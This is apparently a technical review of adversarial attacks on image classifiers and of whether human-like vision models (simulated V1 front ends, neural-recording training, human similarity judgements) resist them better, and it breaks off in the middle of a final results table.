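# Does making models perceive like humans import human perceptual vulnerabilities?

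## What are perceptual vulnerabilities, and what does it mean for a model to see like a person?

An image classifier is a program that labels a picture, for example as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by training on many labelled photographs. Much of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and by some measures the best classifiers now sort it better than the best individual people. But classifiers also fail in ways that people do not. Anyone with access to a network's weights can alter a photograph so slightly that a viewer barely notices, yet the network returns a wrong label, often with high confidence.

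A perceptual vulnerability, broadly defined, is any consistent pattern of error in how a system interprets images. Visual illusions are familiar examples in humans. People seem to be unaffected by most of the image alterations that fool neural networks, so some researchers have proposed fixing classifiers by making them process images more like people do. Whether this also gives models human weaknesses depends on what "more like people do" means and on which weaknesses the model already had.

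### How an attack works

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, each between 0 and 255, giving the red, green and blue values at every pixel. The network turns the list into one score per category and returns the category with the highest score. During training, a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, and calculus gives the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The gradient can also be calculated for the pixels, so an attacker can keep the weights fixed and change the pixel values in whatever direction increases the loss.

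Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a chosen label, and got AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Such optimised changes lowered accuracy far more than random noise did. On pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

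Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. It is computed by optimisation and is meant to alter how a model or a person classifies an input. Researchers limit its size with a perturbation budget. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each value, so "8 on the 0–255 scale" (or 8/255) means that no value may move by more than 8. An ℓ2 budget caps the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two budgets allow different attacks. Moving all 150,528 values by 8 gives a total length of about 3,100. An ℓ2 budget of that size would also let an attacker move about 148 values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest of the picture untouched.

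*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how changes of only 8 out of 255 per pixel can matter when they add up over many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average size m. If an attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε, the score moves by ε × m × n. With ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), weights of size 0.001 and n = 150,528, the score moves by about 4.7, which in a typical classifier multiplies the odds between two labels by roughly a hundred. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the score by about 0.012. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but the paper argues that they behave enough like them for the same attack to work, and a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign fooled most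 of the networks tested.

The standard attack now, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in this form:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, y the correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient for the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction for each value, up or down; α is the step size; and Π, the projection, pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. (The name says "descent" because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.) Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a budget of 8 and steps of 2, ten steps per training image. With those settings, one step on three invented pixel values goes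 like this:

| Original value | Allowed range | Random start | Sign of gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112–128 | 127 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 64 | 56–72 | 61 | − | 59 | 59 |
| 200 | 192–208 | 203 | − | 201 | 201 |

The computer then recalculates the gradient at the new image, since the best direction for one pixel depends on how the others have changed. To steer the model toward a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. But when Mądry and his co-authors restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses were close together, which suggests that the result does not depend much on the starting point.

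### Access, transfer and defence

All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's architecture and weights. Without them, an attacker can compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it also fools the target. A perturbation transfers when it succeeds against a system that wasn't used to compute it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, perturbations computed against a digit network with two layers of 200 units fooled another with two layers of 100 units on 20.3% of images, while larger random noise fooled it on none. In the other direction, the rate was only 6.6%. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) includes models with different architectures and different training data in its definition of transfer. Attacks on people have to rely on transfer, because nobody can compute the gradient of a brain.

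Adversarial training is the main defence. The developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues define the goal as finding the weights that minimise the average loss when each image has the perturbation, within budget, that makes the loss largest. In this report, a robust model is one trained this way, and an ordinary model is one that is not. Adversarial training reduces the vulnerability but does not remove it. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the 2017 method kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack tested. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% under attack in 2024, when ordinary models scored close to 100% on unperturbed images.

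Some defences appear to work only because of gradient masking, a property of a model that makes optimisation-based attacks fail without making the model robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as occurring when the local gradient no longer points usefully toward the nearest adversarial perturbation. The perturbation still exists, and an attacker with a better search will find it. A designer can cause masking by accident, for instance by letting the network's final scores grow so extreme that the computed gradient rounds to zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on the effect. Researchers therefore now prefer AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*,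 recommend it because it combines white-box attacks with one that needs no gradients. Robustness figures based only on PGD, a gradient-based attack, deserve some suspicion, especially for unusual architectures.

### Four things that "human-like" can mean

Human alignment is how closely a model matches people, or other primates, in some respect. Researchers use the term for at least four kinds of match, and which kind they mean matters a great deal.

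One way to measure how closely a model sees like a person or animal is to compare it with neural recordings. An experimenter shows the same images to a model and to an animal with electrodes in its visual cortex, then fits a linear formula that predicts each electrode's response from the activity in one layer of the model. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses on images not used to fit the formula, scaled to allow for noise in the recordings. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) used recordings from monkeys, including 168 electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex, the late stage of object recognition. Across more than 600 models, the neural score levelled off at about 0.48 however much computation went into training. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce,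 Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) found the same levelling-off in eight datasets from monkeys and people. Further training on the recordings raised the score in most cases, so a closer neural match seems to need deliberate work, not just bigger models.

One way to test whether a model sees like a person is to compare their similarity judgements. People look at three pictures, say a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and pick the odd one out. The model's odd one out is the picture left over after pairing the two whose internal representations are most similar. The model is scored on how often its choice matches a person's. Because people don't always agree with one another, the best achievable score is about 67%, and guessing would score 33%. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found almost no relation between this score and accuracy on ImageNet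 (a correlation of 0.099). Training data and training objective affected the score, but architecture had hardly any effect.

*Error patterns.* Two observers can be equally accurate and fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

"Agreement" here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 80% of images, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 78%, κ is (0.78 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.31. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the experimenters measured a κ close to this between one person and another (0.331), but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network.

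*Cues.* Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured shape bias, the tendency to go by shape when shape and texture conflict. They made pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time. Training ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its figure to 81%. The measure excludes answers that match neither cue, so a model can score high while getting most of the pictures wrong.

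A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. CORnet-S, a network built to resemble the primate visual system, led the neural rankings around 2019, and its error consistency with people was 0.066, a hair below plain ResNet-50. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give a more recent set of scores:

| | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on distorted images |
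|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, images blurred first | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

ViT-22B, a very large network from Google, is far ahead of the unblurred OpenCLIP model (an openly available network trained on captioned images) on shape bias and slightly behind it on error consistency. In the last row, blurring the test images without changing OpenCLIP's weights gave it exactly the human shape bias and most of the human error consistency. Either the blur reproduces something the eye does at short viewing times, as Wolff and colleagues argue, or these two scores are easier to change than their names suggest, or possibly both.

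Measures of human alignment generally disagree with one another. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, compared 69 measures over 80 models and found an average correlation of 0.198 between them. The top two models on Brain-Score, a public ranking that averages neural and behavioural scores, ranked 71st and 75th on the neural part. "Human-aligned models are more robust" can therefore mean several things, depending on the measure, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

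A model can score high on error consistency only if it makes mistakes on the same images as people, so on this measure, at least, human failings are part of the target. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible score falls toward zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, because a model that is never wrong cannot share people's errors.

### Illusions, ambiguous images and adversarial perturbations

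Three kinds of image lead observers astray or divide them, and people easily run them together.

An illusion has a right answer that anyone can check, but most viewers get it wrong in the same direction. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, though anyone can confirm with a ruler that they match. In the Watanabe illusion, a slanted line inside a circle points exactly at the top dot in a column of 11. The 131 people tested in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) typically chose a dot near the middle, and five AI models that take both images and text erred the same way.

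An ambiguous image supports more than one reading, and nothing in it decides between them. "The dress", a photograph that people argued about online in 2015, comes close, since neither side misreads the pixels. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) report the usual explanation, which is that viewers who assume bluish light see white and gold, while viewers who assume warm light see blue and black.

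To make an adversarial perturbation, an optimiser changes an ordinary picture, whose label nobody disputes, within a set limit. By convention, the original label remains the right answer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) requires the perturbation to cause a mistake, but not to be invisible or to make the model differ from people. Wiyatno and colleagues, by contrast, require that the changed picture still resemble a valid input to a human. This requirement is common in the field and tends to obscure human vulnerability. If a perturbation counts as adversarial only when people are not fooled by it, human-like vision becomes a perfect defence by definition. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem, but they rely on the original label staying correct after the picture changes, which other researchers dispute.

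### The question in exact form

Take an image x with an agreed label y, a budget ε, and all the perturbations δ that fit within the budget. Let M be the model and H a person, or better, the majority answer of many people under stated viewing conditions, since a glimpse of 63 milliseconds and an unhurried look can give different results. Then define two sets:

A_M = the perturbations within budget for which M(x + δ) is not y

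A_H = the perturbations within budget for which H(x + δ) is not y

Machine-specific weaknesses are the members of A_M that are not in A_H. Shared weaknesses are in both sets, and strictly include only the cases where the model and the person give the same wrong label. If a perturbed image of a cat looks like a dog to one and a toaster to the other, the two errors have little in common. Perturbations that mislead only people matter to those people but are no use for attacking the model.

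Now suppose that the model gives the human answer on every image, perturbed or not. Then A_M and A_H are the same set, so the model has every human weakness and no machine-specific ones. This follows from the definitions, so no experiment can overturn it, and it is almost no help to a developer deciding what to build, because no such model exists. But it splits the problem into two questions that experiments can address.

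If A_H is empty at the budgets attackers use, perfect imitation would be a complete defence, but if it is large, imitation would only swap one set of failures for another. The size of A_H depends on the budget. It may contain almost nothing at a budget of 1, but at a budget of 255 an attacker can replace the cat with a photograph of a dog, so A_H contains many perturbations that should not be called errors.

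A model that scores well on alignment with people need not share their vulnerabilities. All four kinds of alignment score come from photographs, or from photographs with blur, noise or swapped textures, and none tests a model on perturbations optimised against it. Two observers can agree on every natural image and still disagree on a slightly perturbed copy of one, since agreement on x places no constraint on x + δ. However, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that any two sufficiently accurate classifiers share some adversarial perturbations, provided that the images come from a certain kind of random generator. The theorem does not exclude a person as one of the two classifiers. But its guarantee weakens as the permitted perturbation shrinks, and for small enough perturbations its lower bound on the probability of a shared perturbation falls below zero and is uninformative.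 The theorem therefore makes it plausible that people and models share vulnerabilities at some perturbation size, but does not show that they do at the sizes that matter in practice.

Even a demonstrated overlap between human and model weaknesses would not show that alignment harmed the model. Suppose 100 perturbations fool an ordinary model, and 5 of them also fool people. The developer makes the model more human-like, and now only 10 of the 100 fool it, including the same 5. The shared fraction has risen from 5% to 50%, but the model has no new weaknesses. Those 5 are remaining weaknesses, which the model had before alignment and kept when it lost most of its machine-specific ones. Only imported weaknesses count as harm from alignment. These are perturbations that fool people, did not fool the model before, and fool it now because someone made it more human-like.

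To tell them apart, an experimenter needs two versions of the same model, with the same architecture and training images, only one of which has had the human-alignment step. Both must be tested on perturbations already known to mislead people. An ordinary model's failures under white-box attack cannot replace this test. Even if PGD may find a perturbation for every image that fools the model, the one that makes a person see a dog may still leave the model's answer at "cat".

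## Does building or training models to match human vision make them harder to attack?

Several teams have built or trained classifiers to match some aspect of human or animal vision, then compared them with the same classifiers without that change. Some copied the filters of the early visual cortex, some used neural recordings from mice and monkeys, and others used people's judgements about which objects are alike. These comparisons could reveal weaknesses imported from biological vision, but the researchers mainly wanted to find out whether copying it removes weaknesses specific to machines.

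Nearly all of these studies report better "robustness", but the word covers several largely unrelated tests. Adversarial attacks are the only ones that involve an opponent trying to make the model fail. Common-corruption tests apply the same noise, blur, fog or compression to every picture, regardless of the model. ImageNet-C, the usual set, has 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. Distribution-shift tests use unaltered photographs of a kind missing from training, such as breeds of dog that the classifier never met under the label "dog". One of the models below gained more than ten points on corruptions but almost nothing under attack.

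### A simulated visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Most of its neurons respond to an edge or stripe of a particular angle and width at a particular place. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues observed that the networks whose internal responses best predicted V1 recordings were also the hardest to attack. To test whether resembling V1 makes a network harder to attack, they replaced the first block of a standard network with a fixed simulation of V1, the VOneBlock.

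The image first passes through 512 Gabor filters, which are small striped patches that fade at the edges. Each one measures how strongly stripes of its angle and spacing appear at each point. The experimenters drew the angles, sizes and spacings at random from published measurements of monkey neurons, and training never changes them. Half of the filters imitate "simple cells" by setting negative responses to zero. The other half imitate "complex cells", which combine two filters whose stripes lie a quarter of a cycle apart, so that the response stays about the same when a stripe shifts slightly.

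The last stage adds random noise, because a real neuron fires a different number of times each time an animal sees the same picture. The variance of the noise equals the unit's response, as it roughly does in monkeys. The average response is 0.324 spikes in a 25-millisecond window, so a typical unit receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.57, which is larger than the response. The noise stays on during training and in use. Everything after the VOneBlock is an ordinary network, trained in the usual way.

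Dapello and his co-authors compared the result, built on ResNet-50, with the plain network and with two trained defences. The percentages are accuracy on ImageNet pictures:

| | Under white-box attack | Common corruptions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50 with simulated V1 | 51.1 | 40.0 | 71.7 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 52.3 | 32.3 | 62.4 |
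| ResNet-50 with noise and stylised-image training | 17.3 | 52.6 | 74.1 |

A model without adversarial training scored within about a point of an adversarially trained one and lost much less accuracy on unaltered images. The front end also helped AlexNet and CORnet-S.

The near-tie is largely due to the small attack budgets. The ℓ∞ attacks could change each pixel value by at most a quarter of a step to one step on the 0–255 scale, while the adversarially trained model in the table had trained against changes of 4 steps. Image files normally store whole numbers, so saving a picture with quarter-step changes would round the attack away. Ordinary networks fail even at these tiny budgets, so the attacks are useful for telling models apart, but they provide little evidence of how the simulated V1 would compare at the sizes defenders normally care about. Dapello and colleagues report that its accuracy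 falls steadily toward zero as the attack grows.

### How much of the gain is biology?

The researchers also retrained the network with one part of the VOneBlock missing or altered. Replacing the measured distribution of neurons with a uniform one, within biological ranges, changed accuracy under attack by 0.4 points, which is within the error. Removing the complex cells lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Removing the noise lowered it by 30.6 points, to about 20.5%, only four points above plain ResNet-50.

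The filters still matter. Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the full model's improvement, averaged over attacks and corruptions. Noise and filters together achieve much more than the sum of their separate effects. But the fine biological detail seems not to matter for attacks, and it matters only slightly for corruptions. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) repeated the uniform-distribution test on a smaller dataset and found that robustness to corruptions fell by 8.72% in relative terms. The two kinds of robustness can also move in opposite directions. Without its finest-striped filters, the 2020 model lost 3.8 points under attack and gained 1.9 on corruptions.

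A defence that depends on noise may seem robust only because of gradient masking. The network's response to the same picture changes every time, and so does the gradient, so an attacker who follows individual noisy gradients may make little progress. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, is to compute the gradient many times at each step and follow the average. Dapello and his co-authors averaged ten gradients per step. They also checked that attacks with more steps did more damage, as expected when the gradients are useful to an attacker.

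The study's best evidence against gradient masking came from training the model with noise, then switching the noise off during both the attack and the test. Without noise, the model always gives the same answer to the same picture, so random gradients cannot protect it. It still kept over half of its improvement in robustness, apparently because the later layers had learned from noisy training input to rely on features that small changes disturb less.

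Hoak and colleagues, however, suggested that the published robustness could be an overestimate. They had to leave all seven VOneBlock models out of a large comparison of classifiers because AutoAttack would not run on them, which they blamed on altered or masked gradients. This is weaker evidence than a successful attack, and nothing in their paper shows these models failing. But masking is possible even though gradients flow through the whole VOneBlock. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe masking in networks with a fully differentiable front end. Ten gradients per step is also few for such a noisy model, and the later attack on an eye-inspired defence, described below, used up to 100.

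An engineering fix with no neuroscience in it improves robustness about as much as a VOneBlock does, which is a simpler reason to doubt that the gain has much to do with the brain. When a network shrinks an image internally without smoothing it first, fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* compares an AlexNet with a VOneBlock to an AlexNet that only adds smoothing before each shrinking step. The two were about equally robust to attack, and both were more robust than the standard network.

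Later work on simulated early vision has mostly moved away from testing attacks. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a stage modelled on the retina and reports gains on common corruptions. For its smaller test images, it also removes the noise generator, the part that the 2020 result under attack depended on most. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* uses a much more detailed simulation, which classified handwritten digits with random pixel noise better than ordinary networks did, though random noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

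Blurring the input has had similar results. Training on blurred images might push a network toward the coarse shapes that people can recognise from a distance. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* combined this training with a VOneBlock, whose mixture of coarse and fine filters was expected to help, but performance hardly changed. It tested the networks on filtered images, not on attacks. Blurring the input would in any case be an incomplete defence, because the attacker knows the blur, can calculate the gradient through it, and can put the perturbation into coarser patterns that survive.

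### An ensemble inspired by eye movements

Human eyes make small involuntary jumps, called microsaccades, of about 2 to 100 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), while the centre of the eye can resolve detail of about 1 arcminute. Larger movements bring an object in and out of the sharp centre of vision. The brain therefore classifies a stream of shifted and variously blurred views, while a standard network gets a single sharp image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggested that this difference helps explain why people resist attacks, and built a classifier based on it.

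The model makes four copies of each 32-by-32 picture, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and scales the smaller ones back up to full size. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network then receives all four copies together as twelve channels instead of the usual three.

A second component has no counterpart in the eye. The designers attached a small classifier to each of several intermediate layers, having found that an attack which turns the final answer from "dog" to "car" leaves the earlier layers mostly at "dog". A plain average of the layers would still let one badly fooled layer outvote the others. So they combined the scores with a rule they call CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each category's highest remaining score from that category's scores,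 and finally takes a middle-ranking value for each category. With three layers, one of which an attacker has fooled completely, some invented scores work out like this:

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 3 (fooled) | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Plain average | 3.7 | 2.3 | **7.3** |
| CrossMax, using the median | **0** | −1 | −3 |

The average gives "car", and CrossMax gives "cat".

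Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, their models reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 categories) under AutoAttack at 8/255, close to or above the best adversarially trained models of the time. When they attacked a model by optimising an image until the model returned a chosen label, the image came to resemble the thing named, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produces something like static. They hypothesised that, in general, a model whose attacks look interpretable to people will also be robust.

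*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* tested both claims. The evaluators trained the model with the designers' own code and first reproduced roughly the published result. Then they strengthened the attack one step at a time, always at 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
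| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

In the third and most instructive attack, the evaluators replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations against that easier model, and transferred them to the real one. If CrossMax had made the model robust, these perturbations should have failed. They worked better than a direct attack, so CrossMax had been keeping the optimiser from finding the model's weaknesses. This makes sense because CrossMax takes each category's score from whichever layer holds the middle rank, and that layer changes as the attack proceeds, which repeatedly disrupts the optimiser's search.

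A separate check would have revealed the problem earlier. The evaluators retrained the last layer so that every picture was guaranteed to have an adversarial perturbation nearby, then ran the original attack. It found one for only 60% of pictures, when a sound attack should have found one for nearly all of them.

The first version of the evaluation, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size, which made the defence look worse than it was. Fort found the bug. The corrected figures in the table come from only 100 test pictures, so they could be off by a few points, but not by enough to support the original claim. The defence probably does provide some robustness, since an ordinary network scores about zero under the same perturbation limit. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported higher figures for versions with some adversarial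 training (about 78% and 51%). The evaluators did not attack those versions because neither the models nor their training code were public.

Even AutoAttack missed most of the model's weaknesses, so other models that pass it may still be fragile if they use randomness or an unusual way of combining scores. The hypothesis about interpretable attacks also failed, because the model's gradients looked meaningful to people but it was still easy to fool. The evaluators point out that the same was true of an earlier defence, ME-Net.

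### Training on recordings from animals

Instead of designing a brain-like front end, a developer can train a network to respond as an animal's neurons do. The training loss then has two parts:

total loss = classification loss + λ × mismatch with the recordings

The weight λ sets how much the recordings count in the loss. One way to measure the mismatch between the network and the recordings is to compare their responses to pairs of images. If a population of neurons responds almost identically to images A and B but differently to C, the loss rises unless the matching layer of the network does the same.

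Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) were among the first to try this, in *Learning from brains how to regularize machines*. According to Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), *Monkey upload*, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while also training an early layer to respond more like the visual cortex of mice. The mouse responses came from a second model, fitted to real recordings, which could generate as much data as the team wanted. The network became more robust to random noise and adversarial attacks. The study used small greyscale images and predates AutoAttack. Mice are also an odd choice if the goal is human-like vision, because their eyesight is far less sharp than a monkey's or a person's.

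Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify images and predict responses in monkey V1 at the same time. It did better on 9 of 14 common corruptions, and the gains grew as they added more neural data. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, lists this work under adversarial robustness. But the reported gain concerns corruptions, as *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* notes. The literature often uses "robustness" for both corruptions and adversarial attacks without distinguishing them.

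The benefit of training on neural recordings may not come from the recordings themselves, because training a network on any second task limits what its weights can do, and this alone may help. Federer and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on monkey V1 responses and found that it classified better and coped better with wrong labels in its training data. They got similar improvements from random numbers with the same statistics as the recordings, and from real recordings matched to the wrong pictures. Their experiment did not involve attacks, so it cannot refute the 2019 result, but studies of this kind need the same controls.

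In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the late layers of CORnet-S on recordings from the macaque inferotemporal cortex (IT). As Jain and her co-authors summarise it, the fine-tuned model behaved more like people, resisted attacks better, and matched IT more closely, even for monkeys and images held out of training. This is the clearest case in which one intervention improved both human alignment and adversarial robustness. However, the recordings only covered responses to artificially generated images of single objects from ten categories, on plain backgrounds.

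Jain and colleagues tried to go further by matching V1, V4 (an intermediate area) and IT at once. They trained a small network, CORnet-Z, ten times in each condition and tested it on 19 corruptions. Matching all three areas produced no significant gain on any corruption with the alignment loss that earlier work had favoured, but it helped on four (contrast, saturation, fog and frost) with the best of the three losses they tried. With that best loss, networks matched to real recordings did better than networks matched to shuffled ones on 9 of the 19 corruptions, so the content of the recordings mattered. With a third loss, shuffled recordings worked as well as real ones. The researchers did not test attacks, and their networks classified only about 45% of unaltered pictures correctly.

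Copying neurons may improve robustness only up to a point. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, devised a way to compute adversarial perturbations against the activity of neurons in living monkeys. They found that single neurons were no harder to disturb than the units of an adversarially trained network. If people and monkeys are more robust than those networks, the advantage must come from how the brain combines the responses of many neurons, and matching individual responses would not necessarily transfer that advantage to a model.

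### Training on human judgements

The largest attempt to teach human similarity judgements to vision models is AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. It starts from a known fault in ordinary models, which place similar dog breeds close together, as people do, but arrange broad categories badly. One of the networks tested placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they share textures, colours and backgrounds.

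People's odd-one-out choices are expensive to collect, so the team used a small existing set of them to adjust a large model, the "teacher", until it predicted people's choices almost as well as other people could (61.7%, against the ceiling of about 67%). The teacher then judged a huge number of new triplets of ImageNet photographs. For a lizard, a dog and a fern, it might give probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 that the fern, the dog or the lizard is the odd one out. Other networks, the "students", then trained to give the same probabilities. Their loss was

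KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities) + λ × ‖θ\* − θ‖²

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities depart from the teacher's, θ\* stands for the student's original weights and θ for its current ones. The second term keeps the student from forgetting what it already knew.

The treatment brought the models' judgments much closer to people's. On new triplets that compared broadly different objects, the untreated models agreed with the majority of people in 36% to 57% of cases, and the treated models in 66% to 69%. An individual person agrees with the majority about 62% of the time. The treated models were also better at learning new categories from a single example in 32 of 40 tests.

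Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AligNet improves robustness, but the method has not been tested against adversarial attacks. The evidence comes from two sets of natural photographs. BREEDS tests whether models recognise subtypes of a category that were missing from training. ImageNet-A is labelled "natural adversarial examples", but it contains unaltered photographs, selected because classifiers tend to get them wrong. AligNet raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by up to 9.5 percentage points, which is a useful improvement, but no optimiser searched for perturbations that would fool the AligNet-trained models. AligNet changes the distances between the representations of whole photographs, and nothing in its loss limits how far a photograph's representation moves when someone changes every pixel slightly.

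In the preprint of the same work, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) call human judgement flawed and contradictory. They suggest that future methods should learn from people "without adopting human imperfections", but do not say how to do this.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) used human uncertainty more directly in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*. They asked many people to label each picture in the CIFAR-10 test set and trained networks on the full spread of answers. If 70% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 30% call it a dog, the network's targets are 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0. They reported better accuracy on unfamiliar datasets and greater resistance to attack. Unlike AligNet's claim, this one covers computed perturbations. But the gain in resistance is less secure than the gain on unfamiliar data, because AutoAttack did not exist yet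 and softer targets also make a network's scores less extreme, which changes the gradients that an attack follows.

### Shape bias

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias by training it on stylised photographs. Their paper's subtitle says that a stronger shape bias "improves accuracy and robustness", meaning robustness to image distortions. It's natural to guess that this robustness would extend to attacks, since a network that relies on outlines should be unaffected by adversarial perturbations if they work by adding false texture.

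The last row of the first table in this section suggests that training a model to match human vision doesn't make it harder to attack. That network was trained on stylised images and on noise designed to be difficult for it. It beat plain ResNet-50 by almost 14 points on corrupted images but by only 0.9 points under attack, even though the attacks were tiny. Outlines are also made of pixels, so an attacker with access to the gradient can change them just like any other feature the network uses.

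Even robustness to corruptions may not come from shape bias. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained networks on mixtures of natural, stylised and edge-only images and found no clear relation between shape bias and robustness. Stylised images did improve robustness, but they did so by adding variety to the training data, and shape bias was a by-product.

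Across many existing models, those with more shape bias do tend to resist attacks better. The two properties may share a cause. Subramanian and colleagues (2023), cited by Hoak and colleagues, trace both to the range of coarse and fine detail that a network uses to recognise objects. If they are right, a developer who raises shape bias another way should not expect the model to become more robust. The stylised-image result is consistent with this.

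### What the surviving gains are worth beside adversarial training

Adversarial training sets the standard that any rival has to meet. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give recent figures for four adversarially trained ImageNet models, with a budget of 4/255:

| Model | Unaltered images (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
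|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

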